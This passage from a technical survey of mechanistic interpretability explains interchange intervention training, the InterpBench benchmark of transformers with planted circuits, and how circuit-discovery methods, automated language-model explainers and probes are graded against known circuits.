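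h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂,  h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,  output = h₁ + h₂ − 1

A positive output means True, and the network gets all four possible inputs right. The claim being tested is that h₁ holds x₁ and h₂ holds x₂. With the base (False, True) and the donor (True, False), swapping h₁ gives the program a true x₁ from the donor and a true x₂ from the base, so it answers True, but the network computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, which means False. Over all 16 ordered pairs of inputs and both neurons, the network and the program agree on 26 of 32 swaps, an IIA of 81.25%. A single IIT update raised the 0.45 weight to 0.5012 and the 0.5 weight to 0.5512, with small changes to the output weights and the offset, and IIA rose to 100%.

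The update left the two weights of 0.05 unchanged. On the four inputs, h₁ now takes the values 0, 0.05, 0.5012 and 0.5512, so both inputs can still be determined from its exact value. An IIA of 100% therefore establishes that h₁ plays the role of x₁ in the program, but not that h₁ contains no other information.

### Decodable variables and planted ones

Geiger and colleagues also tried IIT on an image task in which each input is a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer that determines which of the other three is the answer. The digits 0 to 3 select the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The network was ResNet18, which is an image classifier and not a transformer. They used IIT to assign each of the four digits in the grid to one quadrant of an early layer. The training data left out certain digits in each of the three answer positions,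 and the test data included them there.

The researchers compared IIT with a training method that only made each digit linearly decodable from its quadrant, which amounts to training the network and a probe together.

| Training | Test accuracy | IIA, training data | IIA, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, with digits made decodable | 0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| IIT | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
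| IIT without swaps between quadrants | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |

Making the digits decodable barely changed how the network used them. The bottom row also shows why a planted mechanism needs to be checked on test data. Full IIT also moved states between quadrants, for example from the donor's top right to the base's bottom left, so each quadrant received digits that the training images never showed there. Without those swaps, the network still had an IIA of 99.5% on the training data, but the mechanism was mostly absent on the test data.

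Their only transformer was BERT, a pretrained language model, which they trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They planted a variable for the logical relation between the two verb phrases in the hidden state at the first sentence's verb. Planting it with IIT at layer 6 or later brought accuracy and IIA close to 100%, but planting it in the earliest layers gave lower accuracy. Training on extra examples made by swapping verb phrases between sentences also produced perfect answers, but IIA stayed very low. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) extends IIT to models whose tokens are pieces of words, training them to represent individual characters.

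### What IIT leaves unconstrained

IIT only ever swaps the neurons that the researcher assigned to a program variable. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that the rest of the network can go on influencing the answer. Their example is a network with three nodes that should compute 3x + 2, with only one node assigned to the program. The network's answers are correct and the assigned node passes its swap tests, yet the other two nodes still affect the output. With invented formulas, such a network might look like this:

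A = 3x + 2,  B = x,  C = −x,  output = A + B + C

Node A is the assigned one. B and C cancel, so the output is always right. With x = 1 as the base and x = 4 as the donor, swapping single nodes gives:

| Node swapped | Network's output | Output if only A mattered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| A | 14 | 14 |
| B | 8 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 5 |

IIT never makes the swaps in the last two rows, so training doesn't discourage the network from changing its output when they are made. If the output did change, the network would be a bad test case, because a method that correctly reported B would be marked wrong against the answer key.

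Strict IIT (SIIT) closes the gap with a further penalty. Let U be a node with no counterpart in the program, and y(b) the correct answer for the base. The strictness loss is

L_strict = Σ Loss( y(b), network(b, U ← U(d)) ), summed over pairs (b, d)

With squared error, swapping B in the example would give a loss of (8 − 5)² = 9. SIIT trains on this loss together with the IIT loss and the ordinary loss for unmodified runs. Its success measure, strict IIA, is the share of swaps of unassigned nodes that leave the output unchanged.

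The strictness loss constrains only the output. An unassigned node may still add a constant that later layers depend on. It may also hold a program variable that a probe can decode but later layers don't use.

### How InterpBench was built

InterpBench is a collection of 86 transformers trained with SIIT, 85 of them on programs that Tracr can compile. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. Gupta and colleagues assigned each attention head of the compiled model to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network, and each MLP to the MLP in the same layer. The new networks have up to four heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, so some of the new networks' heads have no role. Training used 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs per task and usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

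The remaining model carries a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The circuit performs indirect object identification, such as predicting "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to". In the simplified version, one step finds the position of the repeated name, another passes that name on, and the last raises the score of every other name. The network has six layers of four heads. Each step is assigned a whole layer, so the answer key for this model specifies the layer that performs each step but not the head.

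Gupta and colleagues ran their evaluation on the 16 main Tracr-based models, which they trained until IIA and strict IIA both reached 100% on held-out data. Many of the 69 they added later fall slightly short of 100%. For instance, a model that counts how often each token occurs has an IIA of 99.92% and a strict IIA of 99.62%.

The later programs also vary less than one might expect from their number. More than half apply a function to each element separately, such as squaring it or checking whether it is prime. A single MLP can do that without moving information between positions, so these models can't be used to test whether a method can tell a routing signal from an encoded variable.

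### Do the planted circuits hold?

To check the circuits, Gupta and colleagues swapped one node at a time and counted how often the output changed. For tasks with a numerical answer, a difference of 0.05 or more counted as a change. In 11 of the 16 main models, swapping any circuit node changed the output almost every time. Swapping a node outside the circuit almost never changed the output, and the highest rate for any such node was 9%. The compiled Tracr models showed the same separation, but in models trained with plain IIT, swapping nodes outside the circuit often changed the output.

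A second measure compared the whole distribution of predictions. It is 0 when the swap does nothing and 1 when the swap moves the prediction as far from the correct answer as running the donor input would. This measure gave the same ordering, although the SIIT models did not match the Tracr models exactly.

In the model whose program returns its input unchanged, however, at least one circuit node had an effect of 0. A method that left this node out would lose a point, even though swapping shows that the node is idle.

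The separation can be much worse in an ordinary model such as GPT-2 small. On 10,000 examples, swapping a node inside the hand-found circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a node outside it. Some outside nodes had larger effects than some inside nodes. These averages exclude the first layer's MLP, which the original analysis had not studied. Swapping that MLP changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

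SIIT trains models on swaps, so other interventions are a more independent check. Gupta and colleagues replaced each node's output with its average over the dataset (mean ablation) or with zeros (zero ablation). They also mean-ablated all nodes outside the circuit at once. The next table gives the results for six of the main models.

| Program | Largest effect outside the circuit: swap | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Accuracy with all outside nodes mean-ablated |
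|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's so far (frac_prevs) | 9% | 9% | 43% | 0% |
| Share of opening minus share of closing brackets | 0% | 0% | 100% | 53% |
| Label tokens as rare, common or frequent | 1% | 1% | 11% | 95% |
| Remove consecutive duplicates | 0% | 0% | 7% | 83% |
| Extract unique tokens | 4% | 4% | 11% | 89% |
| Label tokens as positive, neutral or negative by emoji | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

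In the bracket model, zeroing a node outside the circuit changed every output, but swapping in the node's value from another input never did. The most likely reason is that the node contributes a constant, which zeroing removes and a swap leaves unchanged. A constant carries no information about the input, so the effect of zeroing the node would not be evidence that it encodes anything.

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of these effects to nodes having small outputs that hardly vary. Their own example, an attention component in the frac_prevs model, fits this explanation less clearly, since its output has a length of 1.51 with a spread of 0.55. They single out a node with similar figures (1.33 and 0.55), in a model that counts words by length, as one whose role they don't understand. They concede that the circuits may not be "entirely true", and add that many researchers consider zero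 ablation unreliable anyway.

The last column is harder to explain away, because replacing the outside nodes with their averages would change nothing if they were constant. They must therefore vary, at least from one position to another. For frac_prevs, accuracy rises from 0% to 84% if errors of up to 0.25 count as correct, and to 99% with errors of up to 0.5, though a network that always answered 0.5 would score 100% at that tolerance because the correct answer is a fraction between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues note that ablating many nodes at once can push any network into states it never met in training. That may well account for part of the drop, but it is still unclear how much of the fraction the planted components compute on their own.

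These problems are concentrated in the more demanding tasks. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) reviewed the tasks and concluded that some don't work as intended and that others are pure memorisation. They considered five of the models then public the most robust, and these are the first five rows of the table. Zero-ablating components outside the circuit had no measured effect in eight of the 16 main models, but none of those eight is among the five.

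### How realistic the weights are

The argument for SIIT over compilation is that it produces more realistic models. Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix across four frac_prevs models. The KL divergence from an ordinarily trained network, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the Tracr model, 0.16 for the SIIT model and 0.12 for the IIT model. But the distribution of weights in one matrix is weak evidence of how a network arranges its variables. The weights could be distributed as in an ordinarily trained network while the computation is laid out in an unusual way.

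The other check is closer to how researchers use such models. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, which finds circuits automatically by patching, at a range of thresholds. At each threshold they removed everything outside the circuit and measured the remaining accuracy. They then correlated these results with those from ordinarily trained networks. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation was 0.57 for Tracr models, 0.80 for SIIT and 0.86 for IIT. SIIT's stricter training may make models slightly less realistic, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference between SIIT and IIT too small to support that conclusion. For this comparison, they trained networks of the same size as the Tracr models, without the benchmark models' spare heads.

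The SIIT models have very small gradients, which may make them atypical. The gradients may be small because training continued until every swap produced the right output. Attribution depends on gradients, so this can affect how discovery methods rank on InterpBench.

### Components, but not directions

InterpBench's answer key lists heads and MLPs but does not specify how a head does its job. Gupta and colleagues state that a model may solve its task through the queries and keys, the values and output matrix, or both.

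Swapping a whole attention head can't always show how the head computes its output. Suppose a program reports whether an "x" has occurred yet. One possible head attends equally to all tokens so far, and the value vector at each position records whether that token is an "x". A later MLP checks whether the average is above zero. Another possible head attends only to x's, or to the start token if there are none, and its value vector is 1 for every ordinary token and 0 for the start token. Both heads' outputs show whether an "x" has occurred, so both pass when the researcher swaps the whole head.

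Inside the head, patching in a donor's values changes the answer only in the equal-attention design, and patching in its keys changes the answer only in the selective one. A claim about what the value vectors represent would be true of one network and false of the other, even though both match the answer key. When Gupta and colleagues scored discovery methods, they therefore counted the whole head as found if a method picked out any part of it.

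The key also omits which directions of a head's output hold the variable. A researcher who finds a direction with DAS can measure its IIA but, unlike in a Tracr model, has no label to compare it with. Because each network does one small task, Gupta and colleagues expected it to have too few variables for superposition to appear, so they did not test sparse autoencoders, which try to separate superposed variables. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* needed many circuits to train a network that locates them, found too few distinct ones in InterpBench, and had to add more.

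### Several circuits, and variables in subspaces

Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained several circuits into one transformer, using four tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether opening brackets outnumber closing ones, removing consecutive duplicates, and removing every repeated token. A token at the start of the input indicates the task, and a spare attention head reads it. The circuits share MLPs but not attention heads. Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped that single neurons would come to serve unrelated tasks, as they often do in language models, but they didn't get as far as testing for this.

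Even the single tasks needed carefully chosen data. Almost all random bracket strings are unbalanced, so a network that always answers "unbalanced" is right about 99% of the time, and most swaps wouldn't change the correct answer. The dataset was therefore built with many more balanced and nearly balanced strings, so that more swaps would change the answer.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso also found a possible loophole in SIIT, which originally swapped one unassigned node at a time. Two spare heads could each duplicate the work of the planted head, and a later MLP could use the majority of the three outputs. Swapping one spare head would then not change the answer, but swapping both could. To prevent this, they included each unassigned node in the swap with a probability of 50%. Gupta and colleagues adopted the change for the 69 later models, but the 16 models in their evaluation predate it.

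Planting variables in chosen directions would let researchers test methods such as DAS against a label, and Gupta and colleagues list this as future work. Anders and Garriga-Alonso considered assigning program steps to subspaces of an MLP but decided against it because they wanted any sharing of neurons to arise from training.

The original IIT paper did something similar in an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. The network had to follow commands such as walking to a small red circle. Geiger and colleagues divided a state of 75 numbers into three slices of 25 and trained them to hold the target's size, colour and shape. They planted the distances to the target in two halves of another state. They then tested the network on commands that combined familiar words in new ways. It produced exactly the predicted sequence of actions after 71% of swaps when the colour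 combination was new and 65% when the size combination was new. The figure was about 5% when the target lay in a new direction or at a new distance.

Training can plant a mechanism in a transformer's residual stream. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions, includes an example that applies IIT to GPT-2's residual stream at layer 8. Tracr-Injection, described above, goes further in supplying labels, because its linear map ties directions in GPT-2-large to the variables of a compiled program.

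## How well patching, attribution and automated explainers recover known circuits

InterpBench lists the attention heads and MLPs that carry out each task in its models, so researchers can use it to grade automated methods for finding circuits. They have also begun to use these models for a harder test, in which an automated explainer is given a component's location and must determine what the component does.

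### Four ways to search for a circuit

Circuit discovery methods treat a network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Each component reads the sum of all earlier components' outputs from the residual stream, so an edge runs from each component to every later one. To patch a single edge, the researcher replaces the earlier component's contribution to one later component's input and leaves its contribution to all other inputs unchanged. A head can have separate incoming edges for its queries, keys and values.

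Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced ACDC (automated circuit discovery) in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. At each edge, it patches in the value from a donor input and measures how much the output changes, usually with the KL divergence between the two output distributions. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently and tests later edges in the network that remains. The result can therefore depend on the order of the tests, and Conmy and colleagues got better results by going through the heads in increasing order of index.

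Subnetwork probing makes all these decisions together by learning a mask. Each component i has a mask value c(i) between 0 and 1, and the lower the value, the more of the component's output the method replaces. Gradient descent then minimises

change in the network's behaviour + λ Σᵢ c(i)

The second term favours small circuits, and a larger λ makes them smaller. After training, the components with high mask values form the circuit. The original method masks nodes, so it keeps or drops all of a node's edges together. An edgewise version gives each edge its own mask value.

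Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces ACDC's many runs with the gradient estimate described in the first section. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies this estimate to edges, averages its absolute value over many pairs of inputs, and keeps the k edges with the highest averages. For the output measure m, the paper uses measures such as the difference between the scores of two answers. The KL divergence from the unpatched network can't be used because it is at its minimum, 0, before any patch, so its gradient there is zero.

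EAP shares the weaknesses of attribution. Syed and colleagues compared its scores with the effects of actually patching each edge in a small model that completes Python documentation, and found only a weak relationship (R² = 0.27). On average, EAP's estimates were about twice as large as the real effects.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) tries to correct this by measuring the slope at several points between the base and the donor. With Z steps, the score of an edge e becomes

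score(e) = |(e(donor) − e(base)) · (1/Z) Σₖ ∂m/∂e at k/Z of the way to the donor|, for k = 1 to Z

The lookup head from the first section shows why averaging slopes over several steps helps. Patching in the donor's query state moved the score gap g from +1 to −1 and changed the output by 4, but attribution gave an estimate of only 0.004 because the curve is nearly flat at the base. With five steps, g is 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6 and −1, and the slopes are about −0.10, −4.20, −4.20, −0.10 and −0.002. Their average, −1.72, times the change in g, −2, gives an estimate of 3.4. This is much closer to 4 because two of the steps fall on the steep part of the curve.

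EAP-IG has two common variants. EAP-IG-inputs moves the network's input gradually from base to donor. EAP-IG-activations does the same to the internal activations, one layer at a time, so the compute it needs also grows with the number of layers.

### Grading a ranking of edges

All four methods have a setting that makes the circuit larger or smaller, so comparing single circuits would partly compare settings. Researchers therefore vary the setting and compute two rates at each value:

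true positive rate = circuit edges kept / all circuit edges

false positive rate = other edges kept / all other edges

The ROC curve plots the fraction of circuit edges a method recovers against the fraction of edges outside the circuit that it wrongly includes, as the score threshold varies. The area under the curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside the circuit. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

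A method can have a high AUROC and still rank many wrong edges above the right ones, because most edges in a network lie outside the circuit. Suppose a network has 1,000 edges, 10 of which form the circuit, and a method ranks 50 wrong edges above all 10 right ones. Each right edge still outranks 940 of the 990 wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.95. But a researcher who kept the top 10 edges would have none of the circuit, and one who kept the top 60 would have five wrong edges for every right one.

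The score also weights every circuit edge equally, whatever it carries. In the compiled frac_prevs model, the position index reaches the attention head through the queries and keys, and the is_x flag reaches it through the values. A method that finds both connections has located a routing signal and an encoded variable, but a researcher can't tell from a perfect AUROC which is which.

### First tests on Tracr, then InterpBench

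Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two compiled Tracr models. One computes the proportion of x's in the input with a circuit of 10 edges, and the other reverses lists with a circuit of 15. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced edge values with zeros instead of donor values. This is weak evidence about how ACDC performs on trained networks, because zeros suit Tracr models unusually well. Most of their activations are already zero, so removing an unused edge is unlikely to disturb anything.

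Evidence on trained networks was mixed. Researchers had to grade methods against circuits that other people had found by hand, and ACDC and subnetwork probing scored about the same on these. Syed and colleagues found that EAP beat ACDC on two of three such circuits and lost on the third. They also pointed out that hand-found circuits are imperfect, which adds noise to the comparison. A method could lose points for finding a real edge that the people who mapped the circuit had missed.

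InterpBench removed much of this uncertainty, since its training forces each circuit into chosen components. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on its 16 main models and compared their AUROCs with ACDC's:

| Method | Compared with ACDC |
|---|---|
| Node-level subnetwork probing | Clearly worse (p ≈ 0.0004, effect size 0.742) |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | Significantly worse, but a close third |
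| EAP | Significantly worse, and poor overall |
| EAP-IG | No significant difference |

The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen score of the other method, with ties counting half, so 0.5 would mean the methods are equal. ACDC beats node-level subnetwork probing in about three comparisons out of four. That is a large advantage, but on one task every method except plain EAP did better than ACDC, and Gupta and colleagues could not explain why. ACDC and EAP-IG did not differ significantly, but 16 models are too few to detect a small gap.

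Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models' very small gradients explain the ranking. ACDC measures real changes in the output, while EAP and subnetwork probing rely on gradients.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If all gradients shrank by the same factor, EAP would rank the edges the same way and its AUROC wouldn't change. The gradients must also be a poor guide to which edges matter, as they are for a saturated attention head. EAP-IG's good result fits this account, since it measures slopes away from the flat region. Uniformly small gradients could still harm subnetwork probing, because the pressure to shrink the circuit would outweigh the weak signal to keep a component. Yet edgewise subnetwork probing also learns from gradients, and it came close to EAP-IG. The node-level version probably does worse partly because it has to keep or drop all of a node's edges together,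 while the grading counts individual edges.

### MIB and the model with a known circuit

A larger comparison followed in 2025. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a benchmark with one track for locating circuits and another for locating single variables, which a later section covers. The circuit track uses four tasks and four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody knows the true circuits of these models, so the benchmark grades faithfulness, meaning how well a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything outside it is replaced:

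f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here N is the full network, C the circuit and ∅ the network with every component replaced. A circuit that behaves like the full network has f = 1. The benchmark computes f for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. One of its summary scores, the circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between the curve of f and the line f = 1, so lower is better.

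Mueller and colleagues also followed InterpBench in training one model with a known circuit for indirect object identification, and computed the AUROC on it. The table shows these results beside the CMD for the same task in GPT-2 small. The interventions used donor values except where the table mentions averages.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
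|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching every edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP with average values | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |

Patching every edge separately has the best CMD in the table and the worst AUROC. It usually ranked edges in the known circuit below edges outside it, even though it measures each edge's effect directly and EAP only estimates it. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and testing edges one at a time can miss their combined effects.

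The AUROCs come from a single small model on which random scores got 0.44, so a gap as small as 0.71 versus 0.73 means little. The larger reversals are harder to dismiss. With donor values instead of average values, EAP did much better in GPT-2 small but slightly worse at finding the known circuit. EAP-IG-inputs generally did best across the benchmark, yet plain EAP matched or beat it on the known circuit. A method's rank for faithfulness in language models is therefore a poor guide to its rank for recovering a known circuit. Because the two columns come from different networks, they don't prove that a faithful circuit can be the wrong one.

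### Choosing between circuits of equal size

When several circuits are available, researchers normally choose the most faithful one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on ten InterpBench tasks and on four tasks in pretrained language models for which researchers had already worked out circuits by hand.

They first needed circuits of the same size, since a larger circuit can preserve more behaviour by keeping more of the network. They made these by replacing k edges in each reference circuit with k edges from outside it. They set k to one edge, or to 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of the circuit, and made 30 random versions at each level where possible. Because no discovery method produced these candidates, any error in choosing between them comes from the evaluation.

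InterpBench's answer key lists components, which Geng and colleagues converted into a reference circuit made of edges. They found that copying only the edges between the listed components could lose part of the computation, so they kept every outgoing edge of each component. In one task, this increased the circuit from 30 edges to 587. The converted circuits gave the same answers as the planted ones on all inputs tested.

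The measured overlap between two circuits depends on which components one compares. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits from transformers trained to predict steps in formal proofs. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes close to a random baseline. Attention heads overlapped much more, but their overlap dropped sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

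Geng and colleagues then scored every candidate circuit twice. Faithfulness was the negative KL divergence between the full network's output and the circuit's, with signals outside the circuit replaced by donor values (resampling), averages or zeros. They judged faithfulness against Q, the share of the circuit's answers on new inputs that matched the full network's, always under resampling. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower Q has the higher faithfulness.

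Accuracy and KL divergence can rank circuits differently. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the full network gives the right one a probability of 0.9 on each of ten inputs. One circuit gives it 0.6 every time, so its answers always match the network's. Another gives it 0.9 on nine inputs and 0.4 on the tenth, so one answer is wrong. The average KL divergence from the full network is 0.23 for the first circuit and 0.06 for the second, so the less accurate circuit looks more faithful.

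On the ten InterpBench tasks, pairs of altered circuits gave these results:

| Replacement outside the circuit | Misranked pairs, lowest to highest task | Misranked pairs, all tasks pooled | Median loss in Q when misranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.7% to 16.3% | 3.1% | 0.5 points |
| Averages | 1.1% to 21.6% | 6.0% | 1.5 points |
| Zeros | 8.4% to 70.2% | 33.2% | 13.7 points |

Under resampling, most of the 4,787 misranked pairs had a small gap, but 1,138 had a gap of at least 5 points. The error rates also depend on which circuits are in the pool. Many candidates had lost at least half of the reference circuit's edges, and a badly damaged circuit is usually easy to tell from a nearly intact one.

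Zero ablation did far worse. In one task, it misranked the planted circuit and an altered one in 72% of comparisons, and the circuits it wrongly favoured had a Q about 61 points lower on average. These figures may be inflated because Q uses resampling, so a zero-ablation score can disagree with it merely because the two methods replace signals differently. InterpBench models are also known to be sensitive to zeros, since unassigned components may supply constants that later layers need.

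Geng and colleagues repeated the test on circuits found by discovery methods. The next table gives the share of pairs misranked under resampling. Both circuits in each pair came from the same method.

| Method | InterpBench tasks | Language-model tasks |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 7.2% | 15.9% |
| EAP-IG | 2.5% | 24.4% |
| ACDC | 8.4% | 20.6% |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 16.2% | 13.2% |

On InterpBench, the average loss in these misranked pairs was at most 0.34 points, so choosing the wrong circuit made little difference. In the language models, the average loss was between 0.9 and 2 points.

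Replacing signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so those components may behave differently than they do in the full network. To test whether this explains misranking, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovered circuits, each with a gap of at least half a point and also misranked on new inputs. For each pair, they restored the full network's own signals on some of the excluded edges. They tried up to 50 random selections of edges per pair and required a selection to correct the ranking on new inputs as well.

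This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings, including 47 of the 50 from InterpBench. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the receiving components, typically just one, was enough. The replaced signals therefore contributed to the wrong rankings. But the search had many chances to succeed, and a restored signal can give the circuit information it would not have computed itself, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily it can also reverse correct rankings.

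The study scores circuits on held-out behaviour, not on overlap with the true circuit, so the circuit chosen in a misranked pair isn't necessarily further from the true mechanism. In the InterpBench results, the circuits that EAP-IG found had an average Q at least as high as the planted circuit's on all ten tasks. On one task they averaged 100%, while the planted circuit scored 97.8%. A high Q therefore can't show that a method has recovered the known mechanism.

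### From location to function

A perfectly recovered circuit still leaves open what each component does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark for this step, AgenticInterpBench. It gives a language model the location of every component in a circuit and asks it to name their roles. The benchmark covers 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 components. Khan and colleagues traced each component back to the RASP variable it was trained to hold, wrote a short description of its role, and assigned one of five tags:

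| Tag | Type of component | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP | 72 | Transforms the value at each position |
| Combiner | MLP | 33 | Merges two or more signals |
| Indicator | MLP | 15 | Detects whether a token has some property |
| Aggregator | Attention head | 32 | Summarises several positions, for example by counting |
| Router | Attention head | 11 | Copies content from one position to another |

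The explainer, HyVE, works through one component at a time. Its language model records how the component behaves, proposes a hypothesis, and writes code for an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the model proposes another, up to three hypotheses in all. It receives the list of tags only after this process. Finally, it describes the task that the whole circuit performs, using some example inputs and outputs.

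GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the four language models that ran HyVE, also graded all the written descriptions. Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two grades. A partly correct role description got half a point. On a sample, these grades agreed well with those of human judges.

| Model running HyVE | Correct tags | Role description score | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without errors |
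|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because the explainer has access to each component's type. Tagging every MLP as a mapper and every attention head as an aggregator would get 104 of the 163 tags right, or 64%. Qwen's 67% is barely above that baseline, and the best model is 15 points above it. The role descriptions are a more demanding test, and no model scored above 0.59 on them. Newer models may do better.

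The task descriptions are weak evidence about the mechanism, because the explainer can often guess the task from the examples. HyVE even instructs its model to trust the examples if they conflict with the roles it has found. Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks with the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It described the task correctly as often as HyVE did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four others it never loaded the network.

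HyVE's failures came mostly from testing hypotheses rather than forming them. In a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models' hypotheses almost always followed from their observations. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests often checked only part of the hypothesis. In one example, an explainer's hypothesis was that an MLP detected spam by combining information from earlier tokens, but the test it proposed did not check the role of earlier tokens.

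For content claims, the most important error would be to describe a router, which only directs where information is read from, as a component that holds the information. The overall scores give little indication of how often this happens, because routers make up only 11 of the 163 components. An explainer that mislabelled all of them would lose less than 7 points. In the published example of a wrong description, the explainer made the opposite error. It wrote that a head mainly passes existing content along, when the head counts how often each token has occurred so far.

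The tags don't isolate this error either. A "router" in the benchmark is a whole attention head, so the tag covers both the routing signal in its queries and keys and the copied content in its output. A component that computes a routing signal usually has some other tag. In the sort_unique program, for instance, one head counts how many numbers are smaller than each number, and a later head uses the count only to decide where to read. By the benchmark's definitions, the counting head is an aggregator. An explainer could choose that tag correctly and still wrongly describe the count as part of the answer.

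For the frac_prevs model, the explainer wrote that the attention head computes the running fraction of x's by attending mostly to the x's. The judges marked the result as right but the attention pattern as wrong, because in the RASP program the head attends equally to all tokens so far. The proposed test replaced the head's output with its average and checked whether the damage varied with the fraction. A head that attends mostly to x's and one that attends equally to all tokens could both pass that test. Patching only the head's keys, using a donor input with different tokens, would help to distinguish them, since a head that attends equally shouldn't respond to the change.

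The explainer may not have been wrong, though. The head's reference role comes from the program, and InterpBench's training constrains what the head outputs but not how it attends, so the trained head may favour x's to some extent. Only measuring its attention would show whether it does. For claims about routing, InterpBench's reference roles are therefore less reliable than a Tracr model's labels.

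Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit in Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers. They had to work out the roles of its ten components themselves, by intervening on 99 sums that the model gets right. Claude described eight components correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had the best role descriptions on the benchmark, got seven wrong.

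Gemini often treated a correlation with the answer as proof of a causal role. This mistake is easy to make with four of the components, whose outputs favour the correct answer when converted directly into predictions (a technique called the logit lens), but whose removal hardly affects the model's accuracy. For the last layer's MLP, the correct answer was among the top five predictions in 57% of cases, but removing the MLP lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%. For the layer 20 MLP, the correct answer was among the top five in just 5% of cases, but removing it lowered accuracy to 74%.

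Single interventions could also mislead by hiding a component's role. Claude first proposed that one attention head was the main carrier of the third number, and rejected the idea when removing the head did no harm. It then proposed that the head was a backup and removed it together with two others that carry the same number. With the other two already removed, removing this head cut accuracy from 41% to 12%.

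## Probes tested on small models trained on specified tasks

Gemini's errors on the addition circuit came from mistaking correlation with the answer for a causal role. Linear probes can lead to the same error, because a probe measures only what can be read from a state. Researchers have tested probes on small networks trained on tasks where the correct output is known for every input.

Small trained models provide weaker ground truth than compiled models, because the researcher knows the task exactly but has to infer the mechanism from interventions. If a probe and a patching experiment disagree, the disagreement is evidence against the probe only to the extent that the patching result is reliable.

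### A letter that the task never needs

Sometimes the task alone is enough to judge a probe. If a network always answers correctly and a variable has no bearing on the correct answer, the network's answers can't depend on that variable. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built such a case with a network that receives two strings of letters, each starting with a or b, and classifies whether their first letters match. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at a random place after the first letter in a random half of the strings.

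The network was a BiLSTM, an older recurrent design that reads a string forwards and backwards. It got every answer right. Yet a probe (a small neural network instead of a linear model) could tell with 90.3% accuracy whether a string contained a c, compared with 50.2% for always guessing the more common case.

The probe's accuracy also did not reliably show how useful the letter was. When c appeared only in strings beginning with a, which made it a partial clue to the answer, the probe scored 91.1%, hardly more than for pure noise. It reached 100% when c appeared in exactly those pairs whose first letters matched. Networks with smaller hidden states did the task equally well, but probes scored lower on them, which suggests that spare capacity allows a network to retain irrelevant information.

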